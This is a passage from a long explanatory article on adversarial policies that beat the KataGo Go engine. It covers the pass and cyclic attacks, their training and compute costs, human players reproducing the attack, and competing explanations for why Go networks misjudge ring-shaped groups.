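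R, for "recursive", runs the victim's search inside the adversary's own search each time it simulates one of the victim's turns. This models the victim almost perfectly when the simulated search uses the same number of visits, though the victim's search has some randomness and may still end in a different move. The computation required grows very quickly. If the victim uses 4,096 visits, an adversary that simulates 300 of the victim's turns needs more than 1.2 million visits to choose a single move.

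The first adversary won far more games with a more accurate model. When KataGo had 8 visits, the adversary won about 15% of games with S and 88% with R. But its win rate with R fell to 8% when KataGo had 16 visits. Giving the adversary more visits of its own with S didn't help.

The later cyclic adversary gained little from more accurate models of the victim, so S, which takes the least compute, was enough. S++ did no better than S, and neither did R in tests with up to 128 victim visits, the most the researchers had the compute to run. An earlier checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) had benefited from R, so the final adversary may have learned a method that works whether or not the victim searches. It played best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more didn't improve it, so the attack does not seem to depend on reading further ahead than KataGo.

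Wang and colleagues also proposed a less compute-intensive way to predict a searching victim, by fine-tuning a copy of its network on the moves it plays against the adversary. This would take about as much compute to run as S, but making the copy requires access to the victim's weights.

### Random weights and a curriculum

The adversary's network starts with random weights, partly because the threat model rules out copying the victim's. Wang and colleagues add that a network that starts out good at Go is likely to become a slightly better player, whereas an untrained network is more likely to explore strange play and find a weakness.

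A random network loses almost every game against a strong engine, so at first it learns very little from the results. KataGo's extra outputs help because the network can learn to predict the final ownership of each point whether it wins or loses.

The curriculum takes care of the rest. KataGo's developers have released networks from its entire training history, which gave the researchers a ladder of gradually stronger victims. The cyclic adversary went through 28 stages:

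1. It played 11 KataGo checkpoints without search, starting with an early 6-block network and ending with the 2022 network.
2. It then played the 2022 network with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and so on, roughly doubling each time until the victim used 131,072.

The adversary moved up to the next opponent once it won more than half its games. The researchers raised this threshold to 75% starting with the 2022 network at 2 visits. Timbers and colleagues had varied only the amount of search. The new training also used older checkpoints, which gave the adversary much weaker opponents to start from.

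The adversary's method changed during training instead of being one early trick that it refined. Early versions that could beat the 6-block network did badly against later networks, and the finished adversary, which beats the 2022 network, does badly against the 6-block network. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have different weaknesses. The early stages probably helped mainly by giving the adversary winnable games while it learned the basics of Go.

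### The pass attack

The first adversary trained on a shorter curriculum of six checkpoints, all playing without search, starting with a 20-block network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Training took 20.4 V100 GPU-days, which the researchers estimate is 0.13% of the compute used to train the victim. The adversary beat the 2022 network without search in 1,047 of 1,048 games.

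The adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It takes secure territory in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo has much more territory. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Automatic scoring leaves the scattered stones on the board, so the adversary gets points for its corner while KataGo gets none for most of the area it had surrounded.

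Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the 3 in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its value output always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The adversary's value output, by contrast, gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning, very close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. A much smaller network can therefore learn to judge these positions correctly. The researchers conjecture that KataGo misjudges them because they look nothing like the positions in its self-play games.

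Much simpler versions of the attack worked against some networks. Without search, the 20-block checkpoint lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and to one that played random moves as close to the edge as possible. The 2022 network did better, but as Black it still lost 45% of games to the edge program, mostly because of komi. None of these simple programs did well once KataGo had at least 4 visits.

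### Whether the pass attack is only a technicality

A Go player who sees one of these games will probably object that KataGo has won, because two humans would remove the adversary's scattered stones and count a huge victory for KataGo. On this view, the adversary has exploited a quirk of automatic scoring, not a weakness in how KataGo plays Go.

One version of the objection is that KataGo had learned, or been configured, to play as humans do and pass once the outcome was clear. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off all such features. KataGo also receives the scoring rules as an input, so it should adapt to them. The rules in these matches were at least as common in its training as any other set, although KataGo's creator, David Wu, estimated that they were used in only a few per cent of the training games, or perhaps 10% to 20% counting rule sets with unimportant differences.

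This shows that KataGo lost under the rules it was playing by, but not that it misjudged which stones were alive. Someone who cares only about Go between humans could reasonably dismiss the result. The results after the researchers made the trick impossible answer the objection better.

The researchers added a passing rule to KataGo's code. The rule relies on pass-alive groups, which the opponent could not capture even if their owner passed on every turn. A known algorithm can identify these groups and the territory they securely enclose. Under the rule, KataGo cannot pass while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. It also cannot play inside that territory, where it might otherwise fill in its own liberties and lose the group.

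The first adversary then lost all 1,000 games of the main test. The rule made KataGo only slightly weaker in normal play, since the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search and 461 with 2,048 visits. However, the rule forces KataGo to keep playing long after a game is decided, which annoys human opponents.

Wang and colleagues repeated the whole method against the patched engine and got the cyclic adversary, which surrounds and captures a large ring-shaped group. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network and all 1,000 against the unpatched one, both playing without search, so the attack didn't depend on the patch. Captured stones come off the board under any scoring rules, so the complaint about scoring doesn't apply to this attack.

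### How the passing rule created a new weakness

The passing rule introduced a new fault in seki. In the researchers' example, Black and White each have stones in the bottom left corner, with two empty points between them. If one player fills either point, the other can fill the remaining one and capture the first player's stones, so both players should leave the corner alone.

Black is ahead and has no useful moves left, so it should pass. The unpatched 2022 network with 128 visits passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched network isn't allowed to pass, because the two empty points are legal moves outside its pass-alive territory. It plays on one of them, loses its stones in the corner, and White wins by 25.5 points.

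The researchers discovered this by accident while training another adversary against the patched network. That adversary started from the weights of an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random ones, and it learned to set up this kind of seki repeatedly. It lost to the unpatched network because that network could pass. The patch had therefore created a new exploit while removing the one that required an early pass.

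This experiment also qualifies the argument for starting from random weights. The adversary started from a trained network and still found an exploit, although that exploit was an artefact of the patch.

### What the cyclic adversary cost

Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 109 times as many as the pass adversary needed. Wang and colleagues used several types of graphics processor and converted between them by measuring how quickly each type generated games. The adversary played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but the games took a lot of computation because in the later stages the victim searched thousands of positions before every move.

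Much of this training did little to raise the adversary's win rate against the patched network with 4,096 visits. The win rate was already 94% after 1,206 GPU-days, and it ended at 95.7%. But the later training was partly preparation for victims that searched far more.

The two relative costs given earlier, 14% and 10%, differ only in the estimate for KataGo's own training:

2,223 / 15,881 = 14.0%, and 2,223 / 21,681 = 10.3%.

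The smaller estimate for KataGo is a lower bound. The project recorded 6,730 GPU-days of computing for an earlier network, which trained on 1.23 billion rows of data, each representing one position from a game. The 2022 network continued from there and reached 2.90 billion rows, but volunteers generated the additional data and nobody had recorded their total computing. Wang and colleagues assumed that the later rows took as much computing on average as the earlier ones, which gives 6,730 × 2.90 / 1.23, or about 15,881 GPU-days with unrounded figures.

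They expected the true amount of compute to be higher. The volunteers' machines used only networks of 40 blocks or more, while the earlier run had included much smaller ones. A full search also used 1,500 visits, up from 1,000 for most of the earlier run. However, KataGo stores and reuses evaluations, and it may have been able to do so more often in the later games, which would have reduced the compute needed.

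If the recorded 6,730 GPU-days are right, a total of 21,681 implies that each later row took about 1.6 times as much compute as an earlier one, which is plausible given larger networks and 50% more visits. The 10% figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, and 14% is best read as an upper limit on the adversary's relative compute.

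## The cyclic attack on the board, and the humans who use it

The cyclic adversary captures a large KataGo group that forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's own stones. KataGo builds the ring itself and plays elsewhere while the adversary surrounds the group from outside.

A ring of stones can be captured like any other group. If it is surrounded and lacks two eyes, it can survive only by capturing the stones inside it or breaking through the stones outside.

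### One game, move by move

A strong Go player on Wang's team annotated a typical game. KataGo played Black, using the 2022 network with the passing rule and 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

The adversary opened poorly. Before move 10, KataGo already estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, and the annotator agrees that a human in KataGo's position would have a large advantage in a high-level match.

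At move 20 the adversary started building a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape called a square four, which would normally be considered dead. For the rest of the early game it played low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which let KataGo dominate the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps the adversary later. KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can judge it safe to ignore a few white moves there.

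At move 74 the adversary began using its "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Over more than 100 moves it surrounded KataGo's stones in the top left and led KataGo to form an isolated group there that connected to itself in a loop.

KataGo could have saved the ring at any time up to move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. The saving moves were simple. The annotator thinks that any human who normally played at KataGo's level would find them trivially, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them too. KataGo used move 189 for something else, and after that the ring could not escape. (Wang and colleagues' text at one point gives move 189 to the adversary, but Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and their diagram shows where KataGo should have played instead.)

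The game lasted another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover the points it lost with the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, games against the patched network usually continue until every point on the board is settled, because the rule restricts when KataGo can pass.

### KataGo's estimate of its chances

In most of these games, KataGo's value output stays above 99% for a long time and then collapses only once no defence works, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

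Wang and colleagues also measured how wrong the estimates were over the course of a game, using 4,096 visits. They used cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. An estimate of 99% gets a penalty of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses. In the games the adversary won, the average penalty was high for most of the game and approached the level of normal self-play only about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

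The collapse isn't always a single drop. In one randomly selected game, the victim's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

### Wins, losses and room on the board

At 4,096 visits, the adversary wins more than 95% of its games, and the margins are large because so much depends on a single capture. The website shows ten of these games, played against the patched network on a board with 361 points. The adversary won seven by between 108.5 and 133.5 points and an eighth by 47.5, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. It gives up most of the board to set up its trap, so it has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

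The cyclic attack also needs a large board. The adversary trained on boards of 7 by 7 and larger, but it builds rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

The annotator also studied ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In every game, the adversary still produced a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four games it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the group. Some of these errors occurred because the adversary modeled KataGo as playing without search. That model predicted that KataGo would continue to leave the group undefended, so the adversary delayed the capture.

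In the other six games, KataGo broke the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the threat, but players with a large lead also make moves like these to tidy up, so it may have escaped without detecting it.

### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues then tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two other engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

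Leela Zero searched with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Each won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network playing with 128 visits. This suggests that both were superhuman and that the best human players would almost never beat them. A novice-level player that plays normally should not win even one game in 30.

The adversary also predicted KataGo's replies even when it was playing Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. Its low win rates may therefore reflect its own limitations more than how well the two engines judge rings. The win rates are also too imprecise to show which engine resists the attack better, because the adversary won so few games. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo.

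### Kellin Pelrine's games

Humans transferred the attack to other Go AIs much better than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help during play.

His method has the same structure as the adversary's. He places a small group where the engine is likely to surround it, then encloses the resulting ring. He then has to make the capture certain before the engine defends. Throughout the game, he must also hold enough of the rest of the board that capturing the ring will win the game.

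Pelrine tested this on the KGS server against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo unconnected to the researchers. It was then the strongest bot available there. He won 14 of 15 games. He then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each searching with 100,000 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues published key positions from four of his wins. The move numbers below come from those positions, so they are only a rough guide to the pace of the attack.

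| Opponent | Inside group or frame of ring set up | Ring enclosed | Engine resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005 | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine handicap stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

In each game the engine had dozens of moves between the enclosure and its resignation. Leela Zero could still have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it. The engine's failure in the nine-stone game is more striking because Pelrine's encirclement had many defects. At move 141 the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured key stones, but it did neither.

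Unlike the adversary in training, Pelrine couldn't see the bot's policy output or practise over a million games. Someone could therefore probably learn an attack on an open-source engine and then use it on a closed one. Pelrine had learned a general plan, which he adapted to different opponents and openings, so the adversary had not just found a fixed sequence of moves that works against only one network.

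The plan was much harder to discover than to use. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

Other players soon copied the attack. They used it to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese engine FineArt, although Wang and colleagues give no win counts for these replications. Online players also came up with new kinds of cyclic position, and KataGo's developer added some of them to its training. Tseng and colleagues report that, despite this training, cyclic attacks still work on the KataGo networks of December 2023 and May 2024, and that a human expert can replicate them.

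### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

Humans who play KataGo in the ordinary way do far worse. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two of three games against KataGo in Seoul. The Korea Times called this the first official series that a human had won against KataGo under such conditions.

KataGo ran on a machine with four RTX 3090 graphics cards, provided by the online Go platform Tygem, and had 20 seconds for each move, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. The newspaper does not name the KataGo network that Tygem used.

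The number of visits is also uncertain. Korea JoongAng Daily wrote that KataGo could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If one variation means one visit, KataGo searched about six times as much as in Wang and colleagues' main test. That would be about 400 times as much as Tseng and colleagues estimate the newer networks need to be superhuman.

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the first game KataGo upset this plan with its second move, an unusual approach to one of his corner stones. He told Son Min-ho, who covered the match for Korea JoongAng Daily, that the move may have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. Shin resigned after 245 moves.

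He won the second game by 4.5 points. He followed a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board, and later cut a large white group in two. In the third game he concentrated on territory and won by 11.5 points, and his estimated winning chance never fell below 95%.

Afterwards Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. In Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he said he had never won with two stones in practice, even against weaker versions of KataGo with less time per move. He thought winning an even game would be impossible even if all of humanity made it a goal.

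Three games are too few to show what handicap would make the contest fair. A player with a 30% chance of winning each game would still win at least two out of three about 22% of the time.

Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to compete with KataGo by playing good Go, even after long preparation, whereas Pelrine, a much less famous player, gave the KataGo bot JBXKata005 a nine-stone head start and won by using its blind spot. These games don't show that knowing the trick gives an advantage of eleven stones, because JBXKata005 was an older bot running on different hardware, and the size of the gap between it and the KataGo that Shin faced is unknown.

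The match also doesn't show whether the KataGo of 2026 would lose to a cyclic attack. Press accounts of Shin's wins describe careful territorial play and one ordinary fight in the centre, with no sign that he tried to make KataGo build a ring.

### Ke Jie's advice to play badly

A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie reportedly said in a livestream that humans could now beat the best Go engines by pretending to be stupid. The fullest account is ifeng's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智* (2026). He said researchers had first used a very weak AI to beat a strong one, and people then found they could do the same. They played messy moves, the engine followed along, and it slowly lost. He said the method worked even for a player who gave the engine nine stones, and he attributed the wins to a bug in the engine rather than real strength.

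This account warrants some caution because the ifeng article is a post that a media account uploaded to the portal, and it mentions no specific game that Ke won in this way. A subscription account had published the same claim on NetEase a day earlier, in *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！靠的不是硬实力是强行扮弱智 装傻欺骗AI* (2026). Neither article is a good source for Ke's exact words.

Ke described a weak AI that beats a strong one, humans who learn from it, and a win after giving nine stones. All three match what Wang and colleagues published in 2023, so he probably meant the cyclic attack. If so, his remarks are not evidence of a new weakness or of how current engines would do against that attack.

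"Playing stupid" is also a misleading description of the method. Pelrine has to get the engine to build a particular shape, then enclose it himself while keeping track of the rest of the board, though his moves may look odd. Programs that played at random failed against KataGo once it used even a little search.

Ke reportedly added that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug when he played it. This can't be tested because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. Engines with a similar design share the weakness, so he might have had a good chance, but "certainly" is too strong.

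### Whether such engines are superhuman

Pelrine's wins raise an obvious objection to calling KataGo superhuman, if the word means playing better than any human. Pelrine beat a KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games and could win even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. In the position at move 189 of the annotated game, KataGo also played worse than many beginners would have.

Wang and colleagues use "superhuman" to describe average-case strength, meaning results against opponents who are trying to play well. Their case rests partly on ELF OpenGo's unbeaten record against professionals. They assume from this record that it would beat the strongest human at least 90% of the time, but acknowledge that the statistics alone don't quite justify this, because 20 straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%. Shin's match against KataGo is more direct evidence, because the world's best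 player lost a game despite receiving a two-stone handicap.

A computer program found the exploit, and Pelrine learned it from the program. Someone defending the word "superhuman" could also cite this, but every top player now learns from engines. Shin spent months studying KataGo before the match, and nobody says his wins don't count as human wins because of it.

In these games the opponent decides how often rings come up, and the adversary produced a ring, or something very close to one, in all ten of the losses that the annotator examined. It is therefore not a good defence to say that every player has weak spots and that rings almost never occur in normal games, though it would be if the positions came up by chance.

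The disagreement is partly about whether one number can describe an engine's strength. On the usual Elo scale, the adversary's 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo at about 4,500 with 512 visits, and it is stronger with 4,096, so the adversary would be rated above 5,100, more than 1,200 points higher than the best human, even though a novice can beat it. "Superhuman" fairly describes how well an engine like KataGo plays against people who are trying to play good Go, but Pelrine's games showed that a human can still beat it.

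## Why Go networks misjudge cyclic groups

KataGo judges the life and death of most groups better than a professional, so its failure on cyclic groups needs a specific explanation. It may have learned a way of counting liberties that fails on these groups. The type of neural network that most Go engines use may cause the error. Or training may include too few cyclic groups for engines to learn how they work. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they lead to different predictions, some of which researchers have tested.

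### Whether the ring matters

The positions in a cyclic attack have other unusual features, including long capturing races, sometimes ko, and enemy stones inside the ring that may share its liberties. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* doubted that the ring alone caused the misjudgments, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, replied that this was evidence for his view, because KataGo handles the other features well when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one. He had also edited many of the misjudged positions so that the surrounding group no longer connected back to itself while the group inside stayed enclosed, and the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were mostly outside it or shared with the stones inside.

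Wang and colleagues built pairs of similar positions. For one pair, they took a position from a real game and changed the colour of a single stone to break the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's status, any liberty count or the best next moves. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two boards very differently.

Wu also tried cyclic positions by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero. All three misjudged the positions badly, so the cause is probably something the engines share.

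### A counting rule that fails on loops

KataGo's network is convolutional. In each layer, every point on the board updates its information using only the points right next to it, including diagonally. Information about a distant stone has to travel one step per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. (KataGo also has layers that send averages over the whole board to every point, but an average doesn't reveal which stones connect to which.)

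Wu suggests that such a network learns to judge a group by passing counts along its stones. Each stone would pass its neighbour its own number of liberties plus the count received from the other direction. In a forum thread about the attack, *Ars Technica article about go*, he describes the rule as roughly "start anywhere on the group and walk along the group in every direction", adding up eyes and liberties until the group ends, which never happens on a ring.

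To see the error, suppose 20 black stones form the outline of a rectangle five points high and seven wide. White fills the inside with a living group whose two eyes don't touch the black stones. White also surrounds the ring from outside, except for two empty points, one above the middle of the top side and one below the middle of the bottom side. The ring has two liberties and no eyes, and it can't capture the stones inside, so it is dead.

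We can apply the rule to the stone in the middle of the top side. It has one liberty of its own, and the stone with the other liberty is ten steps away in either direction around the ring. The last column shows the count if White holds one corner of the rectangle. This breaks the ring but leaves two liberties and keeps the inner group enclosed.

| Steps of passing | Count with the ring intact | Count with one corner cut |
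|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 7 | 2 |
| 40 | 9 | 2 |

After 10 steps, the far liberty has reached the stone from both sides, so the rule has counted it twice. After 20 steps, the stone's own liberty has also come back from both sides. The count keeps growing until the network runs out of layers, so a group that White can capture in two moves looks safe. With the corner cut, messages stop at the ends of the chain and the count is correct.

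A real network would not make such a regular error, because training adjusts each layer separately. But the example reproduces the main finding that breaking the ring removes the misjudgement even when the number of liberties stays the same.

A correct rule has to track which liberties it has already counted, which takes more of the network's capacity. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore connected points and forget to record which ones it has visited. The code then works on branching shapes but fails on loops. Small rings, like the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause trouble, because they come up constantly and a few layers can recognise the whole shape.

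A false eye is an empty point that looks like an eye but fails as one because the stones around it don't all connect. The opponent can force the owner to fill it by threatening to capture some of those stones. In a cyclic group, the stones may connect around the ring, which makes the eye real. Some cyclic groups are therefore alive even though they look dead locally, and a rule that overrates rings will often give the right answer for them by luck.

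### How much of this is conjecture

Nobody has found the counting rule inside a network. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, but wrote in the same discussion that he had no explicit evidence or confirmation for it. His editing experiments show that the ring matters, but any rule that mishandles large loops would fail in the same positions, so they don't establish that the network counts liberties repeatedly.

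KataGo sometimes misjudges a ring with one stone missing, as it did at move 189 of the annotated game. This fits the simple version of the rule less well, because a strict walk along the stones would stop at the gap and count correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably still treats such a group as a cycle. That is reasonable, since strong players also treat stones as connected when the opponent can't separate them, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

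The other observation is that about 40% of the way through its training, the adversary was beating the 2022 KataGo network, playing without search, by capturing large groups that were short of liberties. Most of these groups were not rings. The adversary surrounded them with kos and with single stones that KataGo could have captured. KataGo's network therefore misjudges liberties in other crowded positions too. However, this earlier attack won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, while the later attack on rings won nearly all. Rings may be the worst case of a more general weakness in counting liberties.

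### An engine without convolution

All the engines known to be vulnerable in 2023 used convolutional networks, although for the closed-source engines this is only probable. If convolution causes the flaw, an engine without it should judge cyclic groups correctly. The obvious alternative was a transformer, in which a single layer can pass information directly between any two parts of the board. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

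To find out, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images, and kept KataGo's inputs and outputs. The network has 16 layers and reads the board in patches of two by two points. It learned only from games that transformers had played against themselves, so it couldn't have picked up the flaw by imitating KataGo. They first trained a 4-layer network, then used its games to start training an 8-layer network, whose games helped start the final network's training. The whole process took 563 V100 GPU-days.

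The engine has an estimated rating of 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human had reached, 3,877. With 65,536 visits, its estimated rating is 3,974. A version that played on the KGS server with 65,536 visits and a more parallel search had an estimated rating of 3,848. It reached ninth place on the server and won two of three games against professionals. The engine is clearly at a professional level, but whether it is superhuman depends on the settings and on the accuracy of these estimates.

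The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won only 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. The adversary plays like a novice, so it can't have won those games by playing good Go. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The new version tends to make small groups inside the ring and leave little open space on the board. A human expert could carry out the attack too. Wu, who posts on LessWrong as polytope, agrees in *All of polytope's Comments + Replies* that it is still a cyclic attack.

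The extra training for this attack took 409 GPU-days, about 73% as many as training the transformer took, and it started from an adversary that had already used 2,223 GPU-days. The experiment is good evidence that the transformer has the flaw, but much weaker evidence about how much compute someone starting from nothing would need to exploit it.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a small convolutional engine with the same method. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this engine too, so the weakness it exploits is not specific to transformers. Both engines became vulnerable early in training and showed no signs of recovering. The convolutional engine became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may resist the attack slightly better than convolutional networks of equal skill.

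The adversary also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and the researchers constructed an 11-by-11 position with a ring that the transformer misjudged with 512 visits. These results are evidence against the objection that 16 layers may be too few to work out how a large group connects, because a transformer with too few layers should do better on small boards, where there is less to work out. The researchers accept that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might still solve the problem.

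The result shows that convolution isn't a necessary cause, but Wu's counting rule could still be the explanation, because a transformer can also learn to pass counts between neighbouring stones. Even a network that processes the whole board at once may learn a local shortcut if the shortcut nearly always works.

### A hybrid that does better

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. For full-size Go, they compared a version with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks to a network of ten convolutional blocks. To save computation, they trained both on a million games between strong human amateurs instead of using self-play.

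ResTNet won 60.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, while the convolutional network won 53.6%. It also recognised circular patterns more accurately, with a mean squared error of 1.07 on 24 games released by Wang and colleagues, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. The attack's estimated success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. ResTNet also read ladders more accurately, which suggests that transformer blocks help with long patterns in general.

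Architecture therefore seems to affect how badly a network misjudges rings. But the 24 games were played by an adversary that had trained against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost very few games to that adversary, but it lost most of its games to an adversary trained against the transformer itself. The lower success rate against ResTNet is a good sign, but it doesn't show how ResTNet would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

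In 9-by-9 Go, where Ju and colleagues did train by self-play, a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of its games against KataGo networks. The purely convolutional network won 54.6%, and the best hybrid won 60.8%. Local processing evidently helps networks play Go well, so removing it just to fix a rare error would make them weaker overall.

### Too few rings to learn from

Wu estimates that large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, not counting rings that are already safe for other reasons. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only once every few years, and Go commentators treat it as news. Gleave and colleagues also note that such positions are rare in human games but easy to create on purpose.

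Training puts little pressure on a network to correct an error this rare. If a network gave the wrong player a 99% chance of winning in every game with a large ring, the penalty described earlier would be about 4.6 for each error. If one game in a thousand contained such a ring, the average penalty over all games would rise by only about 0.005. The actual increase is smaller, because the usual rule gets many of these groups right by chance. In self-play, the opponent also tends to make the same error and not attack the ring.

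After their transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely remaining cause. But the convolutional network in the ResTNet comparison had learned from human games, without self-play, and it still did badly on rings. That network was small, and small networks misjudge many things. Even so, self-play can't be the only cause of the flaw. Rarity fits both cases better, because large rings are rare in human games as well as in self-play.

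If rarity is the cause, adding examples should help. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. Wu spent hours adding contrasting cases by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties or eyes, to keep the network from simply treating every ring as dangerous. After two months, when the share of these games had grown to a few tenths of a percent, he reported that the network's policy and value outputs had changed dramatically for many of these positions and were still improving.

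A few examples teach the network a lot about rings, but they have not taught it a general rule, since freshly trained adversaries still beat KataGo with new kinds of ring. Wu noticed in the first two months that some cases were harder to learn than others. A human who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the idea to the next, but KataGo seems to need examples of each type.

### What happens inside the network

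Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. With search turned off, they gave the network three pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, one with a complete ring and one without. One pair was built by hand, one came from a human's game against KataGo, and one was adapted from a game against the adversary. In a fourth pair, used as a control, the ring was already broken and the changed stone did not affect it.

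Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels changed clearly across the entire board when the ring was broken. The same channels stood out in all three pairs but not in the control. They changed less in the pair where the ring was alive anyway.

The researchers also gave the same position to different versions of KataGo, including two that had trained on cyclic positions. The newest of these differed from the 2022 network in the same channels of layer 26. Training on cyclic positions had changed the network's response to a complete ring in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

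This is good evidence that the network processes rings differently from nearly identical groups, and that the added training affected that processing. It doesn't identify the cause, because the researchers observed the channels but did not alter them to see whether KataGo's judgement would improve. The error may also begin before layer 26, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The 2022 network and the newest one already differed markedly by layers 21 and 22, as measured by the largest difference within each layer relative to that layer's largest activation.

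The channels may also be recording a result of the error. Their values change across the whole board and reverse sign depending on whose turn it is. A channel that tracked which player was ahead would do the same, and it would also change less when the ring was alive, because breaking that ring hardly affects who is winning. If so, the liberty count goes wrong earlier in the network.

Work on chess networks suggests a better test. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reviews this work, including a 2022 study in which McGrath and colleagues trained simple probes to read chess concepts from AlphaZero's layers. The probes showed at which layer, and at what point in training, a concept such as having both bishops became clearest. A similar probe could read a group's liberty count from each layer of KataGo. If Wu's hypothesis is right,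 the count would be accurate for a broken ring but too high for a complete one, and the error would grow in later layers as information travelled further round the ring.

Explaining an engine's moves from the outside can't establish why Go networks misjudge cyclic groups. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use language models to find concepts that distinguish good positions from bad ones in both games. They test whether the concepts hold up in new positions, but say this doesn't measure whether the concepts match the engine's internal reasoning.

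### Which explanation holds up best

Convolution is the weakest of the proposed explanations, at least as a complete one, because a strong transformer engine without it also misjudges cyclic groups. Convolution may still make the flaw worse, given ResTNet's results and the transformer's slightly better resistance.

Rarity explains why the error survived millions of games, and the early gains from adding rings to training support that explanation. But it doesn't explain why KataGo got rings wrong in this particular way, or why it learned one kind of ring without learning the others. Wu's counting rule, a shortcut that either type of network could learn, explains the particular error. It predicts that KataGo will overrate a dying ring and that a single cut will fix the mistake. KataGo probably learned a local rule that works almost everywhere and saw too few counterexamples to replace it, but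 this is still a hypothesis because no one has found the rule in the network.

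## Larger networks and longer training

A larger network or longer training might correct an engine's bad rule for counting liberties. A larger network has more capacity to learn the correct rule, and longer training includes more rings of stones that form by chance. KataGo offers a test of this, because until December 2022 its networks kept growing and training without anyone adding positions from the cyclic attack.

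There was already some reason to doubt that longer training would be enough. If Wu is right that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring, the 57 million self-play games behind the 2022 KataGo network included at most about 57,000 of them. More games raise that number but not the proportion, so the error remains an equally small part of what training is meant to correct.

### Why stronger players should be harder to exploit

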